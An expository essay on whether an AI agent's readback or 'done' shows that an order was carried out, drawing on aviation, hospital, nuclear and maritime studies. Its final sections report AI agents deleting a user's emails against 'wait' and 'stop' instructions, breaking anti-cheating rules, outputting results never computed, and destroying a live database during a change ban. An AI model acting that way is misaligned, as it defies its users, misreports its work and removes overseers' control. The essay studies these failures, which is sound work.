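Engineers can build a receiver that, once it accepts a request, guarantees that the target application will act on it. Saltzer and colleagues consider such a design. To keep the guarantee through a crash, the receiver would have to save the request to permanent storage before accepting it, then keep trying until the application had acted. It would also have to recognize repeated requests to avoid acting on them twice.

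Even this isn't always enough. If the target application may fail or refuse, the sender may still need a reply from it. And if one computer should act only when several others can act too, the sender needs a procedure called a two-phase commit. A coordinating program first asks each database whether it can make its change. A database that replies yes has already saved the change and locked the record, so it can finish even after a crash. If they all reply yes, the coordinator sends an instruction to proceed. Otherwise, it sends one to cancel. If the convoy's departure, the escort's schedule and the depot's schedule were in three such databases, the procedure would prevent a lasting mismatch in which the escort's record showed 0900 and the convoy's still showed 0600.

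That "yes" is backed by preparation, which makes it a much stronger promise than the WILCO of an agent that has not yet opened the record. A developer could give an agent the same backing by placing its requests in a queue that a conventional program manages. The officer would then be relying on the queue and the databases, not on what the language model wrote. The guarantee would cover only the records, so a bridge could still close after all three databases had confirmed the new time.

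### Whether the agent is the endpoint

The end-to-end argument seems to justify accepting the agent's "done". According to Saltzer and colleagues, the wanted acknowledgment is "I did it", and it can come only from the application that was to act. The officer gave the order to the agent, so the agent looks like the endpoint and its "done" looks like that acknowledgment.

But the endpoint depends on the task, and Saltzer and colleagues warn designers to identify it carefully. In a telephone call, the endpoints are two people. A listener who misses a word can ask for it again, so a few gaps in the speech are better than a delay to repair them. If a machine records the speech for someone to play later, the listener can't ask for a repetition, so accuracy matters more than a short delay.

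Orders to an agent also have different endpoints. If the officer asks for a draft letter, the agent is the endpoint, and he can read the draft. If he orders a new departure time, the endpoint is the movement system, and the agent is part of the path that carries his request there. The agent's "done" is a second-hand report of what the movement system did. If he wants the trucks on the road at 0900, the endpoint is even further away, at the gate of the motor pool.

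Clark and Blumenthal also point out that the 1984 paper treats the network as unreliable but assumes that the computers at the ends are reliable and trustworthy, and that they trust each other. They imagine a person in St. Louis who has a file sent from San Francisco to Boston and asks both computers for a checksum. Comparing the checksums protects her against damage in transit, but if the Boston computer deliberately corrupted the file and returned the checksum of the correct version, she might have no way to detect it.

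Clark and Blumenthal therefore propose replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". Designers should place a function where the people who depend on it can trust something to perform it properly, whether or not that is at the end of the line. An agent might look up the convoy's record after changing it and report the time it finds there, much as computer B reads the file back from its disk. This is better than reporting from the order alone, but if the officer sees only the agent's message, he still has to trust the agent to have looked up the record and reported the result correctly.

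## What readback catches among people: aviation and hospital studies

Readback has a good record among people, and the best measurements come from air traffic control. Control facilities record their radio traffic, so researchers can compare each instruction with the pilot's repetition and hear whether the controller corrected any mistake. US government researchers have done this for airport towers, approach and departure control, and the en route centers that handle aircraft between airports. There are fewer hospital studies, but one addresses more directly whether repeating and confirming an instruction gets the work done.

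### Controllers and pilots on tape

In the 1990s, the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research center, analyzed tapes from each part of the American air traffic control system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, paid for the work. The FAA's *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* reports the results for the tower controllers who clear aircraft to take off and land. The sample was 48 hours of radio traffic from ten airports, with 8,444 substantive messages.

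Pilots repeated 28% of those messages in full and 37% in part. They answered nearly all the others with a word such as "roger" or a click of the microphone button. In roughly 5,500 readbacks, the analysts found 19 errors, of which the controllers corrected 12. In one of the other seven, a controller cleared an aircraft to take off from runway 12 and turn to a heading of 135 degrees. The pilot read back "heading one two zero", apparently mixing up the runway and the heading. The controller missed the error and had to correct the aircraft's course later.

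Pilots made few errors elsewhere in the system too, but the share that controllers caught varied widely. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*, pooled the tape studies and found readback errors in under 1% of controllers' transmissions. Controllers corrected 66% of these errors on average, from 89% en route down to 50% on the ground frequencies, where they direct taxiing aircraft. Cardosi and colleagues suspected that workload explained the misses, but the tapes don't record what else a controller was doing. The Volpe Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, which covers more than 48 hours at twelve towers, recommends more emphasis on hearback in controllers' training.

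Across all four settings, frequencies were busy enough that pilots made close to one readback error an hour on each, even with an error rate under 1%. If controllers miss a third of these, one wrong readback goes uncorrected about every three hours.

En route, pilots incorrectly read back or asked controllers to repeat 1–3% of messages with up to four pieces of information, and 8% of messages with five or more. These longer messages made up only 4% of the traffic but accounted for 26% of the readback errors. Message length had little effect in the tower, probably because pilots who know an airport can predict most of what a controller will tell them.

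Predicting what a controller will say can also cause errors. One tower controller told a pilot to change to runway 16 left, but the pilot was expecting 16 right and read back 16 right.

The tapes also undercount mishearing, since an analyst can find an error only if the pilot says it aloud. Cardosi and colleagues quote a case in which a crew asked to fly direct to a navigation point. The controller answered "unable", but one of the pilots heard "when able". The other pilot replied with just the flight number, so the controller had no chance to notice the error. That reply would count as an acknowledgment by the loose standard of many of the tower tapes.

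### Why a later study found so many uncorrected errors

The figures looked much worse ten years later. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) analyzed 52 hours of tape from the five busiest approach and departure facilities in the contiguous United States. Pilots repeated far more messages in full than before, but 6.2% of their replies contained an error, and controllers corrected only 58 of 723 errors.

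| Setting and period | Messages read back in full | Readback errors | Errors the controller corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, early 1990s | 71% | Under 1% of transmissions | 89% |
| Tower, early 1990s | 28% | 0.3% of readbacks | 63% |
| Approach and departure, mid-1990s | 60% | Under 1% of transmissions | 60% |
| Approach and departure, 2003–04 | 83% | 6.2% by strict scoring, 1.3% by lenient scoring | 8% by strict scoring |

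Most of the change in the error rate comes from the scoring. Prinzo and her coauthors scored pilots against the FAA's prescribed wording, so answering "eighty knots" to an instruction to fly at 180 knots counted as an error, and so did leaving out the word "heading". Of the 723 errors, 461 were omissions of this sort, and controllers corrected 8 of them. Controllers more often corrected pilots who substituted a wrong number, doing so in 38 of 128 cases.

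Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low correction rate, because controllers still said nothing about 90 wrong numbers. Prinzo and colleagues suggest that controllers let errors pass when they judge them harmless, and report that observers often hear a controller whisper "close enough" after a faulty readback. A correction takes up radio time that another pilot may need. The controller can also watch the aircraft on radar and step in if it starts to do the wrong thing.

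This is convincing for a dropped word but less so for a wrong altitude. The study's breakdown by type of error implies that controllers corrected 17 of 42 wrong numbers in radio frequencies but only 4 of 13 in altitudes. The counts are small, and the tapes can't show whether a controller failed to hear a wrong altitude or heard it and decided to watch the display. If controllers were watching the display, then part of aviation's safety record is due to radar rather than readback.

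Pilots again made more errors on longer messages, especially during approach, when crews are busy. They made errors on 3.8% of messages covering one topic, such as a heading or a speed, and on 25.7% of messages covering four.

Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route*, applied similar scoring to 51 hours of en route tape from 2006. By the strictest standard, 71% of 3,799 readbacks were faulty, but nearly all of those faults were missing words, such as "point" in a radio frequency. Only 4.0% of the readbacks contained a substitution or a transposition. These more serious errors became more common as controllers put more topics into a message, and the study recommends no more than three per message. The same advice would suit anyone checking an order by ear, since the sender has to remember the whole message to compare it with the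 readback.

### Correct readbacks of wrong orders

Controllers sometimes give the wrong instruction and then fail to notice their mistake when the pilot accurately reads it back. Cardosi and colleagues call this a Type II hearback error. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 050 and didn't correct it when the pilot read back 200. Another meant to send one aircraft down to 5,000 feet but sent a different aircraft to 4,000.

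Cardosi and colleagues found 73 errors of this type in 386 reports that pilots and controllers had sent to a confidential safety program. They made up 18% of the communication errors in those reports, and about a third of them left two aircraft closer together than the rules allow. People mostly report errors that had consequences, so the 18% can't be taken as a rate for everyday traffic. Such a rate would be hard to get from tapes, because the order and the readback match on them.

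To catch a Type II error, the controller has to compare the readback with something other than his own words. Cardosi and colleagues recommend the flight strip, a written record of what each flight is supposed to do. This works if the strip is right, but in one report, a controller gave an aircraft an altitude meant for another flight and also entered it in the aircraft's label on the radar screen, so the record he might have checked contained the same mistake. Similarly, if an officer types 0900 instead of the 0800 in the movement plan, a faithful readback shows him 0900 again, but he needs the plan in front of him to see that it is wrong.

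A pilot can read back the right number but misunderstand what it refers to. In one case, a busy controller told an aircraft to turn to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot replied, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller assumed that both numbers were headings, but the pilot meant altitudes of 31,000 and 27,000 feet, and descended too close to other traffic. A readback of "left to heading 270" would have exposed the misunderstanding, so the researchers want pilots to repeat the nouns as well as the numbers.

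### Software that listens for errors

Speech recognition software can check readbacks alongside the controller, without the risk of distraction. It transcribes both speakers and reduces each message to a type of instruction and a value, so that "descend to flight level two seven zero" and "down to two seventy" match. If the values differ, it alerts the controller. HAAWAII, a European research project led by the German Aerospace Center, built such a detector and tried it on radio traffic from Icelandic airspace.

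Because readback errors are rare, the false-alarm rate is critical. Suppose one readback in a hundred is wrong, and the software catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the correct ones. In 10,000 readbacks, it would catch 80 of 100 errors and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alert in seven would be real. Controllers would probably start to ignore the alerts. If the software flagged only 0.5% of correct readbacks, more than 60% of its alerts would be real.

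Even a perfect detector of this design would not flag a Type II error, because the pilot's words match the controller's. It would need the flight plan or the positions of other aircraft to detect that the instruction was bad.

### Laboratory results by telephone

In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004), Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues had laboratory staff who telephoned urgent results ask whoever took the call to repeat the message. This caught 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%.

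Readback is worth the few extra seconds because the caller can correct a misheard result before anyone treats a patient based on it. The error rate is several times what the Volpe tapes show for pilots, although the two aren't strictly comparable. Pilots hear the same kinds of instruction all day in a standard form, while a nurse may take a call about an unfamiliar test in the middle of other work.

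Like the aviation tapes, the study supports using readback to check that a message was received. It provides little evidence about whether anyone acted on it, since the doctor still had to read the note and change the treatment.

### Faster work in the trauma room

El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, went further by timing the work itself. Their result is the best evidence against the view that a correct readback reveals little about execution. They filmed trauma teams at a leading American children's trauma center between January and September 2016. Two reviewers independently watched 89 videos and identified 387 spoken orders from the team leaders. For each order, they noted whether it was audible, whether the leader directed it to a particular person, whether the receiver checked it back, and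 how long the team took to complete the task.

Teams closed the loop on 101 of the orders, about a quarter. Orders took an average of 3.85 minutes to complete. Teams completed closed-loop orders sooner, with a hazard ratio of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3), meaning that at any given moment they were finishing outstanding closed-loop orders at 3.6 times the rate of the others. If that ratio stayed constant over time and a leader gave one order of each kind at the same moment, the team would finish the closed-loop order first about 78% of the time.

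The loop itself could plausibly have caused this. When a leader calls "get a second line in" to a crowded room, each nurse may assume that another will do it. In the study, leaders directed only a third of their orders to a specific person. Once a nurse answers "second line, I'll do it", the others know they can get on with something else, and the leader knows whom to ask if nothing happens.

But people may have been more likely to reply to orders they were going to complete quickly anyway. A nurse with free hands can answer and act at once, while one who is holding a child's neck still may do neither. Short, simple orders may be easier to repeat and are also faster to carry out. Well-drilled teams may close more loops and work faster for unrelated reasons. Nobody assigned orders at random to be open or closed, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. The study did find that advance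 warning from the ambulance crew and the trauma alert level made no significant difference to completion times, so those two factors are unlikely to explain the result.

An earlier simulation study gives some support to the idea that good teams do many things well. In *Clinical efficiency in a simulated emergency and relationship to team behaviours*, Siassakos, Bristowe and colleagues (2011) watched 19 maternity teams treat an actor playing a patient with eclampsia, a dangerous seizure in pregnancy. The teams that gave the essential drug, magnesium, more efficiently were more likely to have used closed-loop communication when giving it. They also declared the emergency earlier and left the room less often. Habits like these could explain some of the advantage in the trauma videos, though it's hard to say how much. A trial that trained randomly chosen teams to close the loop, then timed all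 the teams on video, would give a better answer.

Whether the reply causes prompt work matters less to someone who only wants to know if a task will get done. A reply that merely accompanies prompt work is still evidence of it, as the good sergeant's WILCO was. The trauma result therefore shows that, among people, closing the loop can be evidence that a task will be done, not only that the request was received. The replies were informative because the people were trained, answerable to the leader and surrounded by colleagues who would notice if they did nothing. The result doesn't show whether a language model's reply has anything comparable behind it.

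El-Shafy and colleagues had reviewers watch the videos to establish whether the work was complete, rather than relying on the replies. The team leader, standing a few feet from the patient, could also see for himself whether a second line was in the child's arm. Other tasks are harder to verify by eye. A leader or reviewer may see a nurse inject a drug but be unable to tell whether the syringe held the right dose.

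## Correct acknowledgments followed by wrong or missing action

Work can go wrong even after a correct reply. Investigators have documented this in aviation, in hospitals, in a reactor control room and on ships' bridges. Most of the remedies let the person who gave the order see something closer to the action than a reply.

### The level a pilot repeats and the level he sets

A "level bust" occurs when an aircraft strays from the altitude controllers assigned it. NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, counts any deviation of 300 feet or more, and recorded about 400 in one year in the late 2000s. Edmunds (2010), in *Mode S*, lists a correct readback followed by the wrong action as by far the most common cause of level busts in 2008. He adds that this category describes what happened but doesn't explain why.

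Some pairs of flight levels are especially easy to confuse. Business Air News' *NATS aims to raise awareness of the dangers of level busts* reports that in 2004, eight crews correctly acknowledged a clearance to descend to flight level 110, about 11,000 feet, and then descended to flight level 100. British controllers had adopted special wording to distinguish such levels, which may help pilots hear the right number, but these crews had evidently heard it. NATS did not fully understand why such errors happened, but it suspected busy radio frequencies and heavy cockpit workload.

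After reading back a level, a pilot normally sets it on the autopilot's control panel, and the autopilot climbs or descends to that setting. If a pilot cleared to descend to level 110 (11,000 feet) reads back 110 but sets 100, nothing on the radio reveals the mistake. The controller may find out only when the aircraft descends past 11,000 feet, perhaps toward another aircraft a thousand feet below.

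Newer radar gets the crew's selected altitude from the aircraft's transponder and shows it on the controller's screen next to the actual altitude. NATS switched on this display for the busy airspace around London in December 2005. In one case, a controller had cleared an Airbus A319 to flight level 130, saw that the crew had selected 110, and queried it in time to keep the aircraft safely separated from others. In the standard British query, the controller tells the crew to check their selected level and repeats the cleared one, but doesn't mention the wrong level shown on the screen.

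The display can also show controllers their own mistakes, including some of the Type II hearback errors that an accurate readback hides. One controller meant to send an aircraft up to flight level 170 but gave the instruction to another with a similar call sign. He realized his mistake when the wrong aircraft's selected level changed.

Edmunds reports that, in the London airspace, the risk from causes the display could prevent fell by 63% between 2005 and 2006. Those causes included wrong readbacks, readbacks by the wrong aircraft, and correct readbacks followed by wrong action. The figure weights level busts by severity, so it doesn't mean that 63% fewer aircraft strayed. NATS compared only two years, had no control group, and was also campaigning against level busts among airlines at the time. But traffic was rising, and NATS had introduced no other new tool of this kind. In *Another tool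 in the kit*, Bezzina found two or three European control organizations that used the display. All of them reported fewer level busts, with a drop of about 25% in some cases. The display probably helps, but these comparisons can't show how much.

A controller also has to notice the mismatch. By 2019, several control centers had software that raised an alert when the level the pilot had selected differed from the cleared one, according to *Downlink of pilot selected levels* (2019), a position paper from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation.

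Even a correct setting doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will fly to it. A review of British incident reports found 35 cases in which the autopilot failed to capture the altitude the pilot had selected. *The Problem of Low Efficiency of Vertical Intent Flag in DAPs* (2023), a paper China presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes a case from December 2019. A controller cleared an aircraft down from 8,400 meters to 8,100. The pilot selected 8,100 correctly but entered the rate of descent as a rate of climb, and the aircraft went up. The alert for mismatches between the selected and cleared levels gave no early warning, because the two agreed.

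European engineers had warned controllers about this kind of gap before the London display went live. EUROCONTROL's *Preliminary System Safety Analysis for the Controller Access Parameter service* (2004) describes the selected level as a "digital readback" and tells controllers not to take it as confirmation that an aircraft will reach its cleared level. According to the analysis, the display should help with misunderstood radio messages and crew errors, which accounted for an estimated 13% and 17% of level busts. The display could not help with most of the rest, including those caused by turbulence, late clearances and autopilot faults.

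Pilots still read back every clearance, and controllers still listen. A wrong readback can reach the controller before the pilot has set anything, but a wrong altitude sometimes appears on the screen only seconds before a level bust, as *Use of Selected Altitude by ATC* points out.

### Alerts that doctors opened

In many hospitals, a doctor acknowledges a test result by clicking on it. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) reported what happened after the click at a Veterans Affairs medical center in Houston and its five satellite clinics. When a radiologist marked a scan or X-ray as needing action, the records system alerted the clinician who had ordered it. The researchers counted an alert as acknowledged if a clinician opened it within two weeks, which happened for 979 of the 1,196 alerts.

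A reviewer searched the patients' records for any response to the alerts, such as a further test or a call to the patient, without knowing which alerts clinicians had opened. If the reviewer found none, the researchers usually telephoned the clinician to ask whether they had acted without recording it. The researchers allowed four weeks for a response to an alert.

Timely follow-up was missing for 71 of the 979 opened alerts (7.3%) and 21 of the 217 unopened ones (9.7%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but opening an alert may still help a little. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% range for the difference, from about 2 percentage points in favor of the unopened alerts to about 7 in favor of the opened ones. *Notification of abnormal lab test results*, a companion study of laboratory results, found a difference in the same direction, with timely follow-up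 missing for 6.4% of acknowledged alerts and 10.1% of unacknowledged ones (p = 0.13).

An opened alert is poor evidence that the patient got care. Clinicians had opened 82% of the imaging alerts that received timely follow-up and 77% of those that didn't, so learning that a doctor had opened a particular alert would barely change a manager's estimate of whether anyone had acted on it.

One reason is that doctors could act without opening the alert, by reading the report in the patient's record or hearing about it from the radiologist. Clinicians acted on 74 alerts that trainees had left unopened. The trainee who had ordered the test responded in 34 of these cases, and another clinician responded in the other 40. Opening an alert may also have made follow-up less likely, because it removed the alert from the clinician's list. A doctor who opened one between patients, meaning to deal with it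 later, lost the reminder.

The hospital sent some alerts to two clinicians as a safeguard. After adjustment for other factors, the odds that a result would lack timely follow-up were about twice as high for these alerts (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). Singh and colleagues suspect that each clinician assumed the other would act, and seven of those they telephoned volunteered that someone else was responsible. A trauma leader who gives an order to a whole room runs the same risk, except that here a clinician could acknowledge the alert without taking on the task.

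Timely follow-up was more common when the radiologist also spoke to a clinician. Excluding patients who went into hospital soon afterward, it was missing for 3 of 206 such alerts, compared with 84 of 745 when the radiologist relied on the electronic alert alone. But radiologists probably called only about urgent findings, which doctors would have acted on sooner anyway.

Of the 92 results that lacked timely follow-up, 26 eventually led to a new diagnosis, including 11 of cancer. Singh and colleagues recommended that unopened alerts stay on the screen until a clinician signs a statement of the action taken. They also wanted the records system to track the response to every alert, including opened ones. Tracking is the stronger proposal, because a signed statement is still a self-report, whereas software can check for the follow-up scan.

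### A light that showed the command

The misleading acknowledgment at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, came from a machine. On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open and coolant escaped.

The control room had an indicator light for this valve, added after the valve stuck open about a year earlier. That October, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that the light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The light therefore helped to hide the next failure. Operators believed that the valve had closed, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

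Other indications could have corrected them, but the control room made these hard to use. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell behind and at one point jammed, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. In those conditions, the operators must have found it hard to doubt a simple light that seemed to settle the matter.

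The light was only part of the cause. The plant's emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared the system was filling up with water. The commission concluded that leaving the pumps at full flow would have prevented the core damage, even with the valve stuck open. It also blamed poor training and confusing procedures. But if the operators had known about the leak, they would presumably have worried less about having too much water.

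After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to give operators a direct indication of whether relief and safety valves were open or closed. An AI agent can repeat the original fault if it reports completion based on the command it sent.

### The wheel and the rudder

Ships have the kind of instrument that the operators at Three Mile Island needed. The rudder angle indicator on the bridge shows the rudder's position, which may differ from the wheel's. After giving a helm order, an officer can listen to the readback and the completion report, then check the indicator.

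This check worked on a ship heading down the river from Melbourne's docks, according to an interim report from Australia's transport safety investigators, ATSB (2023). The pilot ordered ten degrees of port rudder. Nine seconds later, he saw on the indicator that the rudder was still amidships and repeated the order. The helmsman replied that the wheel was at port 10, and the master and chief mate confirmed it, but the rudder was not responding to the wheel. The helmsman had reported the wheel's position accurately, but the order was meant to move the rudder.

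The master of the ferry *Blue Puttees* ordered 10 degrees of port rudder, and the helmsman repeated the order correctly but turned 10 degrees to starboard. Pierre Murray of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, described it to the trade magazine Professional Mariner. About 42 seconds passed before the master noticed the error, when he saw the ship's heading line on the radar swinging the wrong way. A change in heading takes longer to appear than a wrong rudder angle. The ferry, with 398 passengers aboard, had reached 9.6 knots, a speed at which it would cover about 200 meters in 42 seconds. The master put the propellers full astern but could not stop the ship before it ran into a wharf.

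People may not check an indicator promptly even when it is easy to see. The Nautical Institute's *Fatigue and weak bridge practices contribute to expensive accident* (2021) summarizes a US National Transportation Safety Board report on a bulk carrier in a port channel. The bridge was dark, and the lit indicator was easy to see. When the pilot ordered 20 degrees of port rudder, the helmsman answered "Port 20" but applied 20 degrees to starboard. The pilot took about 11 seconds to spot the error. A new order and a burst of full power stopped the swing about 38 seconds after the original order.

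Checking the rudder after one order does not guarantee that a later order will be carried out correctly. On the Columbia River, the pilot of the *Sparna* ordered the rudder hard to port and complained when he saw that the helmsman had applied only 35 degrees, the ship's standard hard position. Less than a minute later, after several more orders, he called for "starboard 20". The helmsman confirmed the order but moved the rudder to port 20, according to Professional Mariner's *Helmsman's steering error cited in Columbia River bulker grounding*.

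A helmsman who turns the rudder the wrong way can't always catch the mistake by checking his own work. *Wrong helm applied and vessel grounds*, an anonymous case published by the Nautical Institute, describes a master who ordered 10 degrees to port and a helmsman who applied 10 degrees to starboard. Within seconds the master ordered 15 degrees. The helmsman looked at the rudder indicator, repeated the order, and increased the rudder to 15 degrees on the same wrong side. If he had confused port with starboard, he would have misread the indicator just as he misread the order. Good bridge practice therefore has someone else check the indicator after each order.

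### Why nuclear operators repeat orders and also check valves

Nuclear operators treat hearing an order and carrying it out as separate problems. The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories, published *Guide to Good Practices for Communications* (1992) for the first and *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) for the second.

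Three-part (or three-way) communication ends before anyone touches a valve. Independent verification takes place after the work. A second qualified person goes to the component and compares its position with the one the written procedure requires, without relying on the first operator's word. In software terms, this is a postcondition check, which tests whether the system is in the ordered state after an action. The verifier works separately because someone who follows a colleague to a valve may assume the colleague has gone to the right one.

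The Three Mile Island accident also shows why this check is needed. About eight minutes in, an operator discovered that two valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed when they should have been open. If a supervisor had ordered someone to reopen them after earlier work, a correct readback would not have revealed that they were still closed.

A hypothetical example shows why operators keep both readback and verification. Suppose that in every 1,000 orders, operators mishear 10 and turn the wrong valve in another 10 that they heard correctly. Suppose readback catches 90% of the misheard orders, and verification catches 90% of both kinds of mistake. Readback alone leaves 11 mistakes uncorrected. Verification alone leaves only 2, but all 20 persist until the verifier arrives. With both procedures, 11 mistakes reach the plant and about one remains after verification.

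The delay matters because a wrongly opened valve can drain a tank before the verifier arrives. For steps that nobody can undo, operators may instead use concurrent verification, in which two people confirm that they have the right component before either operates it. Checks at the component take a second person's time and, in a radioactive area, can expose that person to radiation, so plants reserve them for components whose position matters enough to justify the time and exposure. A readback takes a few seconds, so operators can use it far more often.

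## Whether an AI agent's readback shows that it understood

A correct readback may be poor evidence that anyone will turn the right valve, but among people it often shows that the receiver understood the order. People repeat orders from memory and in their own phrasing, so a misunderstanding can change the words. The pilot who answered "leaving 310 for 270" revealed that he was thinking of altitudes, though the controller missed the clue.

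An AI agent doesn't have to repeat an order from memory, because the text of the order is still in the model's input as it generates each word. It can copy "0900" perfectly even if it is about to use the number wrongly, so an agent that has misunderstood the order will usually produce the same readback as one that has understood it. Typed orders also rarely arrive garbled, so most of the errors that readback catches over the radio don't occur.

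Language models are very good at rewording text, so an agent might paraphrase an order well and still apply it badly. A paraphrase may therefore not be much stronger evidence of understanding than a word-for-word readback, even though the model has to find new words.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. They first explain why exams work for people. Someone who wrongly thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a few questions to discover the misunderstanding.

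In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. People hold only a limited set of interpretations, F_h. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that separates f* from every other interpretation in F_h, so a person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the whole keystone correctly but its f still differs from f* on other questions. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.)

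An officer who trusts a readback assumes that repeating an order correctly shows understanding of it. That may be reasonable with a helmsman, who can misunderstand a helm order in only a few familiar ways, but a model could repeat the order correctly and still misunderstand it in ways that no helmsman would.

The experiment covered seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted a concept, write examples under set constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

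The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. The published failure rate for classification is 0.55 on a scale where pure guessing scores 1, which means they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

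Some of this gap would probably appear in people too, since many students can define a dominant strategy but then fail to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to this objection with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Scores from people who took the same test would be more convincing. Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that it made success on further questions only modestly more likely.

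The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a brief search found no replication or criticism that used 2026 models, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current agent. Changing a departure time is also much easier than writing a slant rhyme. The experiment does show that a model can describe something correctly and still be unable to do it, and an officer can't rule that out from the wording of a readback.

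Newer studies have found similar gaps in other kinds of work. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers from start to finish, reports that agents often showed a strong grasp of a paper's method and wrote structurally complete code but got the numbers wrong. Sometimes they output plausible results that they had never computed.

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), researchers gave three models more than 8,000 prompts, many of which combined a formatting instruction with another task. Compliance with the formatting fell by 2–21% when the models had the other task to do, although the instruction was still in the prompt. A more prominent reminder brought compliance back to 90–100%. The models could presumably have recited the instruction they were about to break. But the reminder's effect suggests that readback might help an agent comply, because repeating an order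 just before acting puts it at the end of the text the model is working from.

### The email agent that was told to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting messages. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshot. Over three minutes, she asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, and twice told it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

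Yue said that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step that shortens a long conversation, and she said the agent lost the instruction then. The screenshot is good evidence that the agent kept going after she objected, but the cause is less certain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she thought she might have missed one. The case is good evidence that an agent can break an instruction it has received, but not that this agent had read the instruction back, because the published messages don't show it agreeing to wait.

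Compaction is routine in long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task eventually fills that space. The surrounding program then has a model summarize the work so far, discards the original conversation, and continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out "wait for approval" and the instruction isn't stored anywhere else, the agent can no longer consult it.

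Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's case as an experiment. Their agent, which ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, could list, read and delete emails, and had the same instruction not to act. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue, without authorizing any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction.

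The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction accounted for a large share of the deletions but not all of them.

If the user had asked for a readback at the start, it would probably have been correct, and the agent would have kept to it for a while. A readback after compaction would have been more useful, because in most sessions the agent had lost the instruction by then, and the user could have noticed that it was missing. For a long task, the officer could ask for the order again after each compaction, or a developer could have the program restore the original order automatically. Wang and colleagues tried something close to the second option, storing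 constraints separately and adding them to each summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for the existing methods they tested.

More capable models also drop instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The summarization prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51. Some agents broke the rules before their context was first summarized, so forgetting can't explain when the cheating began.

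Salle and colleagues also examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to touch. An agent can often recover a requirement from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. In the convoy example, a summary would be more likely to keep "change the departure to 0900" than "don't contact the depot before the commander approves".

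### Rules that stay in view

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported agent accidents offline and ran five current models on them. In one reconstruction, based on a coding agent that deleted a company's live database during a ban on changes, the project's tests wipe the live database whenever anyone runs them. An agent could read back the ban perfectly and still destroy the data by running the tests to check a repair.

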